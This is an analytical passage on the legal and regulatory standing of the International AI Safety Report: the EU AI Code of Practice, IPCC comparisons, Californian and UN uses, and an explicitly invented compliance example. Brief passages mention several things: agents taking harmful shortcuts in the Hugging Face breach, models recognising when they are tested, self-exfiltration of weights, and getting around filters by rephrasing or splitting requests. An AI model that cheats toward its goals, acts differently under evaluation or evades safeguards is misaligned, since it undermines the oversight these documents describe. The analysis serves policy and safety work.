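The Report differs most from the IPCC's assessments in the role of governments. Government delegates approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, in meetings with the scientists, who make sure it stays consistent with the underlying chapters. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government that took part cannot easily dispute the text afterwards. Governments give the Report no such approval, so a lawyer cannot quote its executive summary as something governments have accepted.

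IPCC authors also grade their findings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to assign a level of confidence from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Bengio and colleagues use ordinary words without such a scale. Under the IPCC's method, they would have had to rate the evidence for calling content filters "very effective", and readers could have seen whether they considered it robust.

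The IPCC has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, each with several rounds of external review, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). The Report's writers produced two editions and two Key Updates in 13 months. An AI survey on the IPCC's schedule would be of little use to anyone who has to show the state of the art. But the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's whole process in 2010 at the request of the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair. The Report does not appear to have had a comparable review, which would be a good way to answer concerns like Kahl's.

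Giving governments more say would not necessarily make the Report more reliable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI, but warns that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present their systems' risks conservatively. Broad participation gives an assessment legitimacy but also lets those interests influence it. As a compromise for the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that an advisory council could change a report's wording only by a two-thirds majority for each amendment.

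Some researchers would prefer to have both a UN panel that involves policymakers, as the IPCC does, and continued work on the Report, with its focus on advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for this arrangement.

### Comparison with EU industrial reference documents

EU environmental law shows how a technical survey can lead to a binding number. Large industrial plants, such as refineries and steelworks, need a permit under the Industrial Emissions Directive. For each sector, the European Commission organises an exchange of information between member states, industry and environmental groups. Its staff in Seville turn this into a reference document on "best available techniques", with data from working plants, cost information and a separate section on emerging techniques.

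The Commission then puts the main conclusions to a vote of the member states and adopts them as a legal act. The conclusions usually give a range of emissions that a plant can achieve with the best available techniques. The permitting authority must set limits that keep the plant's emissions within this range in normal operation. It may allow an exception where local or technical conditions would make the cost disproportionate. Existing plants generally have four years to comply.

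| Feature | The Report | IPCC assessments | EU reference documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say on the text | The Chair | Scientists for the chapters, with governments approving the summary | The Commission, after member states vote on the conclusions |
| Description of strength or performance | Ordinary words and scattered figures | Graded terms for confidence and likelihood | Ranges based on data from working plants |
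| Costs of each technique | Rarely | Sometimes, for ways of reducing emissions | Usually |
| Legal effect | None of its own | None of its own | Permits must respect the adopted conclusions |

A similar document for output filters would start with results from running the same test on many filters in real products. It might then give a range for how often attackers succeed within ten attempts, and a maximum share of harmless requests that a filter may refuse. The Report describes techniques and includes some remarks on which are widely used. It lacks the common data, the costs, the performance range and a procedure for turning a description into a duty.

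Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, a summary of a panel discussion, records that Bengio himself and Alondra Nelson, one of the senior advisers, noted a missing layer of "policy options" between scientific evidence and legislation. They proposed that scientists set out possible courses of action without choosing between them. For filters, scientists could list possible pass marks with the cost and remaining risk of each, but someone with legal authority would still have to choose one.

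## Tracing the Report's place in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Office has that legal authority for the most capable models on the EU market, and the Code is its main document for judging providers. The Code doesn't set pass marks for safeguards either. It requires the state of the art for some things and a looser standard for others, which affects where citing the Report could help.

### Where the Code requires the state of the art

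The first recital of the Safety and Security chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the general expectation of at least the state of the art. Recitals guide interpretation, but the numbered Measures and the appendices contain the detailed commitments. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy of the full text, shows that the wording varies.

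| Provision | What it covers | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | The Signatory's safety framework, when first written and after each update | State of the art |
| Measure 3.2 | Evaluations of what the model can do and tends to do | At least state of the art |
| Measure 3.3 | Modelling how a risk could come about | At least state of the art |
| Measure 3.4 | Estimating the probability and severity of harm | At least state of the art |
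| Appendix 3.2 | Elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do during a test | At least state of the art |
| Appendix 3.3 | Testing whether safety mitigations work | At least state of the art |
| Measure 5.1 | The safety mitigations themselves | "Appropriate", which includes being robust enough against attack |

The Code is therefore stricter about how an output filter is tested than about the filter itself. The developer whose filter misses requests written in a simple cipher would probably breach Appendix 3.3 if its testers tried only plain requests, even if other safeguards made up for the filter's weakness. Under the same appendix, Signatories must also consider whether anyone has already got round a mitigation and how likely its effectiveness is to change, so a good result from last spring would not be enough.

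Appendix 3 also contains some of the chapter's few concrete figures, such as a suggested minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. It explicitly requires outside testing unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or the Signatory searched early and found nobody qualified.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a stricter standard for safety mitigations than the final Code, requiring them to be "proportionate and state-of-the-art". The final wording lets a Signatory defend an older method if it is good enough for the risk. Under another recital, a provider that achieves equal or better safety by more efficient means is advancing the state of the art, so a Signatory may also use newer methods and need not choose from any survey.

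Under Measure 10.1, a Signatory must keep track of its justifications for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method, and show them to the AI Office on request. These justifications are the most natural place to cite the Report. The Signatory is allowed to wait until the AI Office asks before compiling the material, but by then its staff may not remember which edition was current when they made the decision. The Measure requires Signatories to keep technical documentation for ten years. It is less clear whether this also applies to the justifications, so a cautious Signatory would keep both for that long.

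The Code's timetable is faster than the Report's. A Signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months. It must also give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. With some exceptions, it must update the Model Reports on its most capable models every six months. An update is also required if better evaluation methods have materially undermined the Signatory's case for accepting the risks. A Signatory that waited for the International AI Safety Report's next edition to learn about such methods could be months late.

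### The final text and its drafts

The final chapter does not name the Report, even in the glossary or the appendices. A compliance file should cite the official PDF for the chapter's wording. The Code is official only in English, and the Future of Life Institute warns that the translations on its site are AI-generated. A German translation would probably render "state of the art" as *Stand der Technik*, which already has a different meaning in German law.

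The chapter does name a report by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights. Under Measure 7.3, a Signatory describes how far its security measures align with international standards or other relevant guidance, such as the RAND report. This gives the report a little normative force, since a Signatory may depart from it but should expect to explain the difference. The third draft had set RAND's security level 3, or an equivalent, as the minimum.

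RAND's report suits this role because it defines checkable levels. The Code's glossary similarly defines the outside attackers that security measures must withstand as comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The February 2026 edition of the Report contains no such scale for output filters, so a reference to it in Measure 5.1 would have given an auditor little to check.

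An earlier draft did name the Report. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the European Commission dates to 19 December 2024, explains how the drafters chose the risks that every Signatory would have to assess. One consideration was whether major international frameworks and guidance sufficiently recognised the risk. The draft gives four examples: the Report's interim version of May 2024 (the first full edition did not yet exist), the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, an interim report by a UN advisory body and an OECD paper.

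The second draft also defined "state of the art" in a way that would have suited the Report better. For model evaluations, it meant methods that a majority of AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators. A survey by about 100 experts is reasonable evidence of what most researchers accept. The final definition refers to the forefront, where a single laboratory may be ahead of the rest. A survey that takes months to write and review is weaker evidence of where the forefront is.

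The third draft also asked Signatories to align their criteria for acceptable risk with best practices endorsed by "widely recognised international institutions, bodies, or groups of experts", or with AI Office guidance. The Report's contributors are surely such a group, but they endorse no practices, so this wording would not have given the Report much of a role. The final text omits it. Neither the third draft's commitments nor its opening measures name the Report. A lawyer who wants to argue from the drafting history should also check that draft's list of risks and the first draft. DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* mentions international standards and global best practices among the first draft's guiding principles.

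### Indirect routes

A Signatory can still cite the Report in a literature review. Measure 3.1 requires Signatories to gather information that is relevant to a risk but not tied to one model. It lists literature reviews as a possible method, along with market analyses, incident databases and expert interviews. These methods are only examples, so no Signatory has to read the Report.

A Signatory must, however, use the information it gathers when it designs its evaluations, models and estimates risk, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If its literature review cites the February edition, the AI Office could therefore reasonably ask what the Signatory did about that edition's warning that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

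Endorsement by the AI Office would be a more formal route. Under Measure 2.1, a Signatory listing possible risks takes into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, or other initiatives that the AI Office has "endorsed for this purpose". The measure gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as its example. (The Scientific Panel is an EU body under the AI Act, separate from both the Report's Expert Advisory Panel and the UN panel.) The Report could qualify, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the main official page on the Code, does not mention the Report. The EU nominated someone to the Report's advisory panel, but that hardly counts as an endorsement under Measure 2.1.

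The best-documented route runs through Article 56(1) of the AI Act, under which codes of practice take "international approaches" into account. Appendix 1.4 of the Code refers to this article when it sets out four specified risks that every Signatory has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

The second draft, which cited the interim version of the Report, had a similar list of risks plus large-scale illegal discrimination. There is therefore a documented link between the Report and the Code's list, but it shows only a modest influence, because the interim version was one of four examples under one of several considerations. Most international documents on advanced AI discuss these risks, so the drafters might well have chosen the same list without the Report.

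Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1.4 concern which risks a Signatory must examine, so even if the AI Office endorsed the Report, a Signatory could not use that endorsement to show that its output filter is state of the art.

### Shared authors

The strongest connection between the two documents is the people who wrote them. Bengio chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the January 2025 edition, was a vice-chair. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to that edition, chaired the working group on governance. Marta Ziosi, the first author of the paper on open problems, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment. Drafting the Code took nine months and ended in July 2025, so the January 2025 edition came out partway through.

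Most of this has an innocent explanation. Few people know the field well enough to write either document, and it helps if both use the same concepts. The AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. The chairs also had many critics to answer, so none of them could simply have copied a favourite passage from the Report into the Code. The initial consultation drew 427 submissions, the survey on the first draft 354 and the survey on the second 336.

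But the overlap does weaken arguments that count the Report and the Code as two independent judgements in favour of a measure. For example, the February 2026 edition describes content filters as "very effective", and Measure 5.1 of the Code lists the filtering of inputs and outputs as an example of a safety mitigation, but Bengio had the final say on the first and chaired the group responsible for the second.

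Circularity is a more serious problem, because the February edition in turn cites the Code as a new risk management practice. A company might write a safety framework because it wants to sign the Code. The next edition of the Report would then count it among developers with frameworks, and the company could cite that count to the AI Office as evidence that providers accept such frameworks as best practice. Each step would be accurate, but the Code itself would have caused part of that acceptance.

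How much this overlap matters depends on the claim. The results of the human attacks on Anthropic's classifiers did not depend on who drafted the Code, so the overlap need not stop a Signatory from citing them. It matters more for claims about adoption, particularly because the Code defines best practice by what providers accept. An assessor can check whether the evidence of adoption dates from before July 2025. Adversarial training passes this check because developers used it long before the Code existed. Later evidence is still relevant, but it may show only that companies are complying with the Code.

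### Measure 5.1 and the Report's safeguards

Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations. Most have a counterpart in the February 2026 edition, though not always in section 3.3.

| Example in Measure 5.1 | Closest entry in the February 2026 edition | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Filtering of training data | Partial, because the Code's example is data that could make a model's written reasoning misleading, while the Report's main evidence concerns dangerous knowledge |
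| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Content filters | Close |
| Changing the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, adversarial training | Close |
| Giving access in stages | Access control and user vetting, release and deployment strategies | Close, but in section 3.2 |
| Tools that help other actors reduce the risk | Watermark detectors, and perhaps the measures for society in section 3.5 | Loose |
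| Quantitative safety guarantees with high assurance | Mathematical proofs of safety | Close, but developers hardly use them in products |
| Safe ecosystems of AI agents, for instance through model identification | Ecosystem monitoring, tools for tracing models | Loose |
| Emerging methods, such as making written reasoning transparent | Chain-of-thought monitors, interpretability tools | Close |

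The examples in Measure 5.1 range from routine filters to guarantees that nobody can yet give for a large language model. A Signatory therefore cannot justify a mitigation just by citing the list. The mitigation must also withstand attacks such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules) and hostile retraining, given how the provider releases the model, so an output filter is inadequate for an open-weight model.

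The Report's criticisms of safeguards may be more useful than its praise. Measure 7.3 requires a Model Report to describe each mitigation's limitations, and the weaknesses in section 3.3's summary table can serve as a first, incomplete checklist. If a Signatory described its unlearning method without mentioning that further training can often restore the removed knowledge, the AI Office could find the omission by checking the Report, which is free and public.

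Other parts of the Code cover some of the Report's safeguards. Measure 3.5 lists watermarks as a way to monitor a model after release, and Appendix 4.4 lists sandboxes as protection against a model copying its own weights out of the company. Appendix 4.4 is stricter than Measure 5.1, because a Signatory that does not use the listed security measure has to achieve the same objective in another way. An engineer who looked only at Measure 5.1 might wrongly conclude that sandboxing is optional.

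### Legal status and enforcement

The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signatories can rely on it, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Other providers have to demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Commission lists 21 Signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not include Meta, Nvidia, Naver or Magic, whose frameworks the February edition compares.

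The Report could matter more to a provider that has not signed the Code. A Signatory can organise its case for compliance around the Code's Measures, but other providers have only Article 55, which does not define "state of the art". They need another account of what the field does, and the Report is an obvious candidate. They would still have to show that their own evaluations reflect the state of the art.

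The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the Office's powers under the AI Act. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also require a provider to take a model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

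The EU's other standard, the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in Article 8, will apply later. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027. Those for high-risk systems built into regulated products will apply from August 2028. A developer preparing a file now for a model that poses systemic risk should therefore concentrate on Article 55 and the Code.

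The AI Office may not be able to examine many technical arguments in depth. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a statement published with the final chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs supported expanding the AI Safety unit to 100. They also worried that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking frontier developments, and proposed a foresight unit to do it. Busy officials without such a unit would probably turn to existing surveys. This is speculation, but the Report may influence how they read a Signatory's file even though no legal text refers to it.

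### AI Office practice so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler concludes that the AI Office expects these providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, the AI Office is starting to use the Code as a standard even for companies that rejected it.

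CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Safety and Security chapter "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations in other countries. A minimum standard is hard to reconcile with a duty to be at the forefront. If every leading provider follows the chapter, its methods will become best practice, and the state of the art will have to go beyond them. If a Signatory relied on the same safeguards for several years, they could stop meeting the standard.

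The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on other providers' models, and a whistleblower tool. These make it easier for others to cite the Report against a provider. For example, a company that built a product on the model with the leaky filter could complain that its supplier ignored a weakness the Report describes, and the supplier would have to respond even if it had not cited the Report itself.

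The Hugging Face breach has increased the pressure on the AI Office to use its powers. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, a Signatory reports a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of becoming aware of the model's role. Benifei's complaint does not establish whether OpenAI met that deadline.

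The AI Office could give the Report a formal role without rewriting the Code. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance, so one sentence in such guidance would be enough. The question might come up in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which works on applying the Code consistently. A revision of the Code could also give the Report a formal role. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would fall in the summer of 2027.

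Outsiders may not find out soon whether Signatories already cite the Report. Measure 10.2 only requires them to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories provide the justifications under Measure 10.1 to the AI Office alone, if it asks for them.

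## How governments and international bodies use the Report

Governments' uses of the Report are easier to trace than companies', because ministers and legislatures publish much of what they write. Most cite it as background evidence about what AI can do and how it can go wrong. Others use it to argue that a subject deserves discussion or research. A legislator or regulator could also base a specific requirement on it. In that case, someone's legal duty would change if the Report disappeared, which is not true of background citations, however many there are.

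### Background evidence in Britain and Australia

The clearest example of background use comes from the government that commissioned the Report. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, sent the January 2025 edition to the chair of a House of Commons committee with a letter dated 29 January 2025. He described it as a "scientific evidence base for policymakers globally" that makes no policy recommendations, and promised to put a copy in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. Placing it there makes it easy for members to find and quote but gives it no legal effect.

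Kyle also expected the Report to become an important resource for policymakers. More recently, British ministers have used newer British evidence. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a figure from tests that the UK's AI Security Institute had published in May. *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), a written question and answer from the House of Lords, discusses international regulation of superintelligent AI. Wood's answer for the government mentions the institute and an international network on AI measurement that Britain chairs, but not the Report. The answer is short, so this omission proves little by itself. Still, a minister who needs a current figure has good reason to prefer a test published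 in May to a survey of research from before December.

Britain also has little law that could give the Report a formal role. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October, that the government has not introduced the binding rules for the most powerful models that it promised in 2024. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but by October they had not used this power.

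In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the British framework. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to decide what risk is acceptable, advised by researchers and accountable to Parliament. The Report would serve as advice in such a system, but ministers would have to set the threshold. The committee also suggests that Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. If Parliament created one, courts would have to decide what a developer could have done, and the Report would become more useful as factual evidence.

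The Australian government has republished summaries of both Key Updates. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) says the update aims to provide "scientific information to support informed policymaking" and notes that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations. However, the department adds its own agenda-setting conclusion that the update "points to the need for more work on governing the use of AI".

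The department's summary of the second Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, states that 12 companies published safety frameworks in 2025. The update's own wording is more careful, so a compliance file should cite the update instead. Neither summary contains requirements or recommendations for developers, so publication under the government's name does not make the Key Updates Australian guidance.

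### Summits and research agendas

The Report was intended from the start to help set agendas. According to Kyle's letter, the interim version came out for discussion at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the January 2025 edition came out shortly before the Paris summit that February. The next edition also came out shortly before India's AI Impact Summit.

In February 2026, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced that the findings "will inform discussions" in India. This was the publisher's forecast, so it is poor evidence of what the delegates discussed. The same press release quotes Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in the Indian government, which hosted the summit. He highlights model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and if-then commitments as practical approaches, and writes that the Report is intended to help people "shape national strategies".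 His statement shows which ideas interested the host government, but it doesn't commit India or any company to adopting them.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of an April 2025 scientific conference, explicitly builds on the Report. It sorts research problems into developing trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after deployment. A developer could cite it to show that researchers consider a problem unsolved, but it does not specify how well a safeguard must perform. Its abstract describes the Report as "backed by 33 governments". That number seems to include the 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN that nominated advisers to the January 2025 edition, although at least the OECD and the UN are not governments.

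The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), like heise online, presents the Report's descriptions as advice, writing that the February 2026 edition "recommends layering multiple approaches".

### From the Report to a California statute

California's use of the Report comes closest to a legal requirement. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill that month, asked three academic leaders for a report on how the state should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was published on 17 June 2025. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that they "build directly upon" the Report in describing AI's capabilities and risks. They evidently mean the January 2025 edition but use the title of the interim version, so anyone following the citation should check which text they have. Bengio and others reviewed the draft.

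They adopt the Report's "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and acting too late, and infer that if evidence is scarce, policy should produce more of it. Their own solution is public transparency, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful events.

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. The legislature's opening findings refer to the California working group and its report, and another finding expresses concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In the working group's report, Bommasani and colleagues had used nearly the same words to list risks that, according to the International AI Safety Report, have growing but unclear evidence. Their list also included large effects on the labour market, which the finding omits. The phrase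 probably came from the International AI Safety Report and reached the statute through the working group's report, although the statute does not acknowledge the international source.

The law's duties show the resemblance too. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days of discovery. Incident reporting is the kind of evidence-producing measure that Bommasani and colleagues wanted. The International AI Safety Report influenced the thinking behind the law, but neither the findings nor these duties name it, and the duties do not depend on it.

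Two provisions leave some room for citing the Report. One requires a developer's framework to describe how the company approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Report is not a standard, and it cannot represent an industry consensus because mostly academics and non-profit researchers wrote it. It could at most be evidence of what companies do. For safety frameworks, the legislature's findings are a better source, since they already describe publishing such frameworks as "an industry best practice".

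The other provision concerns who has to comply. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must consider whether definitions such as "frontier model" still reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The Report would be an obvious source to consult, so it might help change which companies the law covers, without affecting how good their output filters have to be.

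### What making a document a standard looks like

The same statute provides a way to give an outside document legal force. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead. The developer complies with state law to the extent that it meets the document's requirements, and failing to meet them violates state law.

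The Report could not be designated in this way because it is not a federal document and contains no reporting requirements. The lack of reporting requirements would be an obstacle in almost any jurisdiction, because the Report is a survey that makes no recommendations and so gives companies little to comply with.

None of the British, Australian or Californian documents described here makes the Report a standard, and neither does the EU Code. Courts or regulators elsewhere may have done so. A lawyer whose argument depends on this would need to search the case law and official guidance of the country concerned, because a government can cite the Report without making it a standard.

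### The UN panel

Governments now have a second scientific assessment of AI to cite, from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a list the Secretary-General recommended. The members, who serve in a personal capacity, write annual reports and shorter thematic briefs for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that was due to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

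Like the Report, the panel must produce work that is relevant to policy without prescribing any. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls itself the first global scientific body on AI and describes other expert assessments as valuable but limited by geography, sector or "lack of continuity". It does not mention the International AI Safety Report at that point, but the remark about continuity has some merit, because the panel has a standing mandate from the General Assembly, while the Report has so far depended on a commission from the British government.

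The February 2026 edition has a long chapter on risk management, while the panel's preliminary report covers management, governance and reliability in two pages, followed by a page on open-source AI. The panel counts over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary company commitments. It finds them fragmented, concentrated at the company level and rarely designed to measure their real-world effects. The section does not give engineers technical details such as how an output filter fails.

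The panel is more useful on who can check safeguards and whom they protect. It reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards may not suit local patterns of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money. A developer that has tested its filter only in English should expect a regulator elsewhere to ask about these gaps. The panel also writes that evaluators must assess the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, not just the model. That is rather firm language for a body that does not prescribe policy, although it concerns scientific method more than law.

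*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, covers the Hugging Face breach and goes further towards policy. It presents the methods it reviews from other industries as "possible options for decision-makers" and recommends none of them. This is close to the layer of policy options that Bengio and Alondra Nelson had described as missing. The panel published the brief as an advance unedited version and intends to post updates at the same address, so a citation should include the version date of 21 September 2026.

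Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats a company's failure as a technical fault in its models. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI built them to do. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and only weak rules against cheating, so harmful shortcuts were predictable. Tucker and colleagues would rely on corporate liability, which does not require settling the dispute about catastrophic risk.

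The criticism of the brief's emphasis is fair, but the brief does attribute the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices about training, testing and deployment. It also discusses liability and warns that courts would face difficult questions about causation and what counts as reasonable care, which would give them another reason to consult the Report as evidence of fact.

The panel's independence is also disputed. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close links to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The panel states that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings, which protects the text from government influence but doesn't address influence from donors. The preliminary report includes a section on the panel's donors, which readers can use to start checking the allegation.

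### One chair and two assessments

Bengio leads both projects, but he has less power over the UN text.

| | The Report (February 2026) | The UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio's role | Chair, with the final say on wording under the 2024 procedures | Co-chair with Maria Ressa, among 40 members |
| How the others were chosen | The Chair selects the writers, and governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends members, and the General Assembly appoints them |
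| Agreement behind the text | The writing team decides, and advisers need not agree | Broad consensus, though members need not endorse every point |
| American and Russian participation | Neither government has a nominee on the advisory panel | Two members from the United States and one from Russia, in a personal capacity |

These differences make the UN panel somewhat useful as a check on the Report. Forty people whom Bengio did not select, including some from countries with no nominee on the Report's advisory panel, have broadly agreed on a text that covers some of the same topics. If they repeat a finding from the Report, it is harder to dismiss as the opinion of one chair or of the British government.

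But the two reports do not always confirm each other independently, because the preliminary report cites the February 2026 edition. It relies on that edition for the evidence dilemma and for part of its finding that governance instruments are fragmented and insufficient. A compliance file that cited both documents for either point would count some of the same evidence twice. The panel's statement about unsafe answers in other languages rests on separate research, so it adds independent evidence. An assessor can identify the overlap by checking whether the panel cites reference 10 or 21, which are both entries for the Report, one as a website and the other as a preprint.

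Because Bengio chairs both the Report and the panel, anyone who persuades a regulator that his public campaigning or other roles have coloured one assessment will probably raise the same doubt about the other. The two can still suggest different conclusions, as the February edition and the panel's September brief do on loss of control.

So far the second assessment has probably done more to strengthen the Report's political reach than its technical authority. It hasn't taken much of that authority for itself either, because engineers who want details about safeguards still need the Report, even if governments that want a UN mandate can cite the panel. This could change if the panel publishes its planned brief on governance instruments and how well they work, which would cover much of the same material as section 3.2.

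## Citing the Report in a safety case or compliance file

An engineer who uses the Report's details about safeguards must still write a claim that a reviewer will accept. The following example is invented, including every figure about the provider, Tarn. In December 2026, Tarn offers a hosted model in the EU, which customers use over the internet without being able to download its weights. Tarn's tests cannot rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Tarn has trained the model to refuse such requests, runs separate classifiers on users' inputs and the model's outputs, and monitors accounts. Its draft compliance file says: "Our safeguards are state of the art, as the International AI Safety Report confirms."

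The situation is realistic. According to the November 2025 Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out this kind of misuse.

### Step 1: fix the legal standard

Tarn has signed the EU Code, and its model poses systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter applies. The chapter requires "appropriate" safety mitigations and at least state-of-the-art techniques for testing them. Tarn's draft sentence describes the filters as state of the art, but the Code requires them to be good enough for the risk. The sentence also leaves out the testing.

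Tarn should therefore make two claims, one about the filters and one about the tests. It also needs to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and Measure 7.2 of the AI Office's Code requires a detailed justification, including the safety margin. A provider that had not signed the Code would start from Article 55 of the AI Act instead.

### Step 2: find the entry and copy it exactly

The relevant entry is "Content filters", in the summary table of section 3.3 of the February 2026 edition. It describes filtering as "a very effective way to reduce accidental harms and misuse risks", then adds the caveats about computing power and attacks. Tarn's file should record both sentences, along with the edition, section, entry name and series number, DSIT 2026/001. The series number helps because the editions and Key Updates have similar titles. The November 2025 Key Update, for example, is DSIT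 2025/042.

The exact words matter too. "Reduce" is weaker than "prevent", and the entry does not mention biological weapons.

Tarn should also read the rest of the section, since a weakness of its filter may appear under another heading. According to the summary at the start of section 3.3, users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A classifier that checks one message at a time could easily miss the second method. Tarn's account monitoring might catch it, but some forms of misuse are hard to detect, according to the entry on monitoring users.

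### Step 3: open the study behind the entry

For the words "very effective", the entry cites *AI Control* by Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023), which is about getting useful work from a model that may be trying to sabotage it, not about weapons filters. The entry cites Anthropic's study of classifiers only beside the name of the safeguard. Tarn therefore cannot claim that the Report judged Anthropic's results "very effective", let alone Tarn's own filter.

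Anthropic's study is closer to Tarn's problem, but its best-known figure doesn't apply to Tarn's case either. That figure, over 95% of attacks stopped, comes from classifiers that Sharma and colleagues trained using rules about chemical weapons to protect Anthropic's own model. Tarn needs evidence about biological weapons on a different model.

The study's account of what counts as a serious failure is more useful to Tarn. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice gains a lot only if the model reliably gives specific, correct answers to the vast majority of the questions that come up. The novice cannot check the answers, so occasional leaks are of limited use. The study therefore concentrates on "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat the safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

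Tarn can adopt this definition if it explains where the definition comes from. It should also acknowledge that a trained biologist who lacks one step may need only one answer, and that a system that leaked that answer would still pass a test for universal jailbreaks.

### Step 4: compare what other providers do

The precautions in the Key Update date from 2025. Best practice under the Code depends on what providers accept at the time, so Tarn should open the latest system card and safety framework from each leading provider and record:

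- which hazard the provider tested
- which safeguards were switched on
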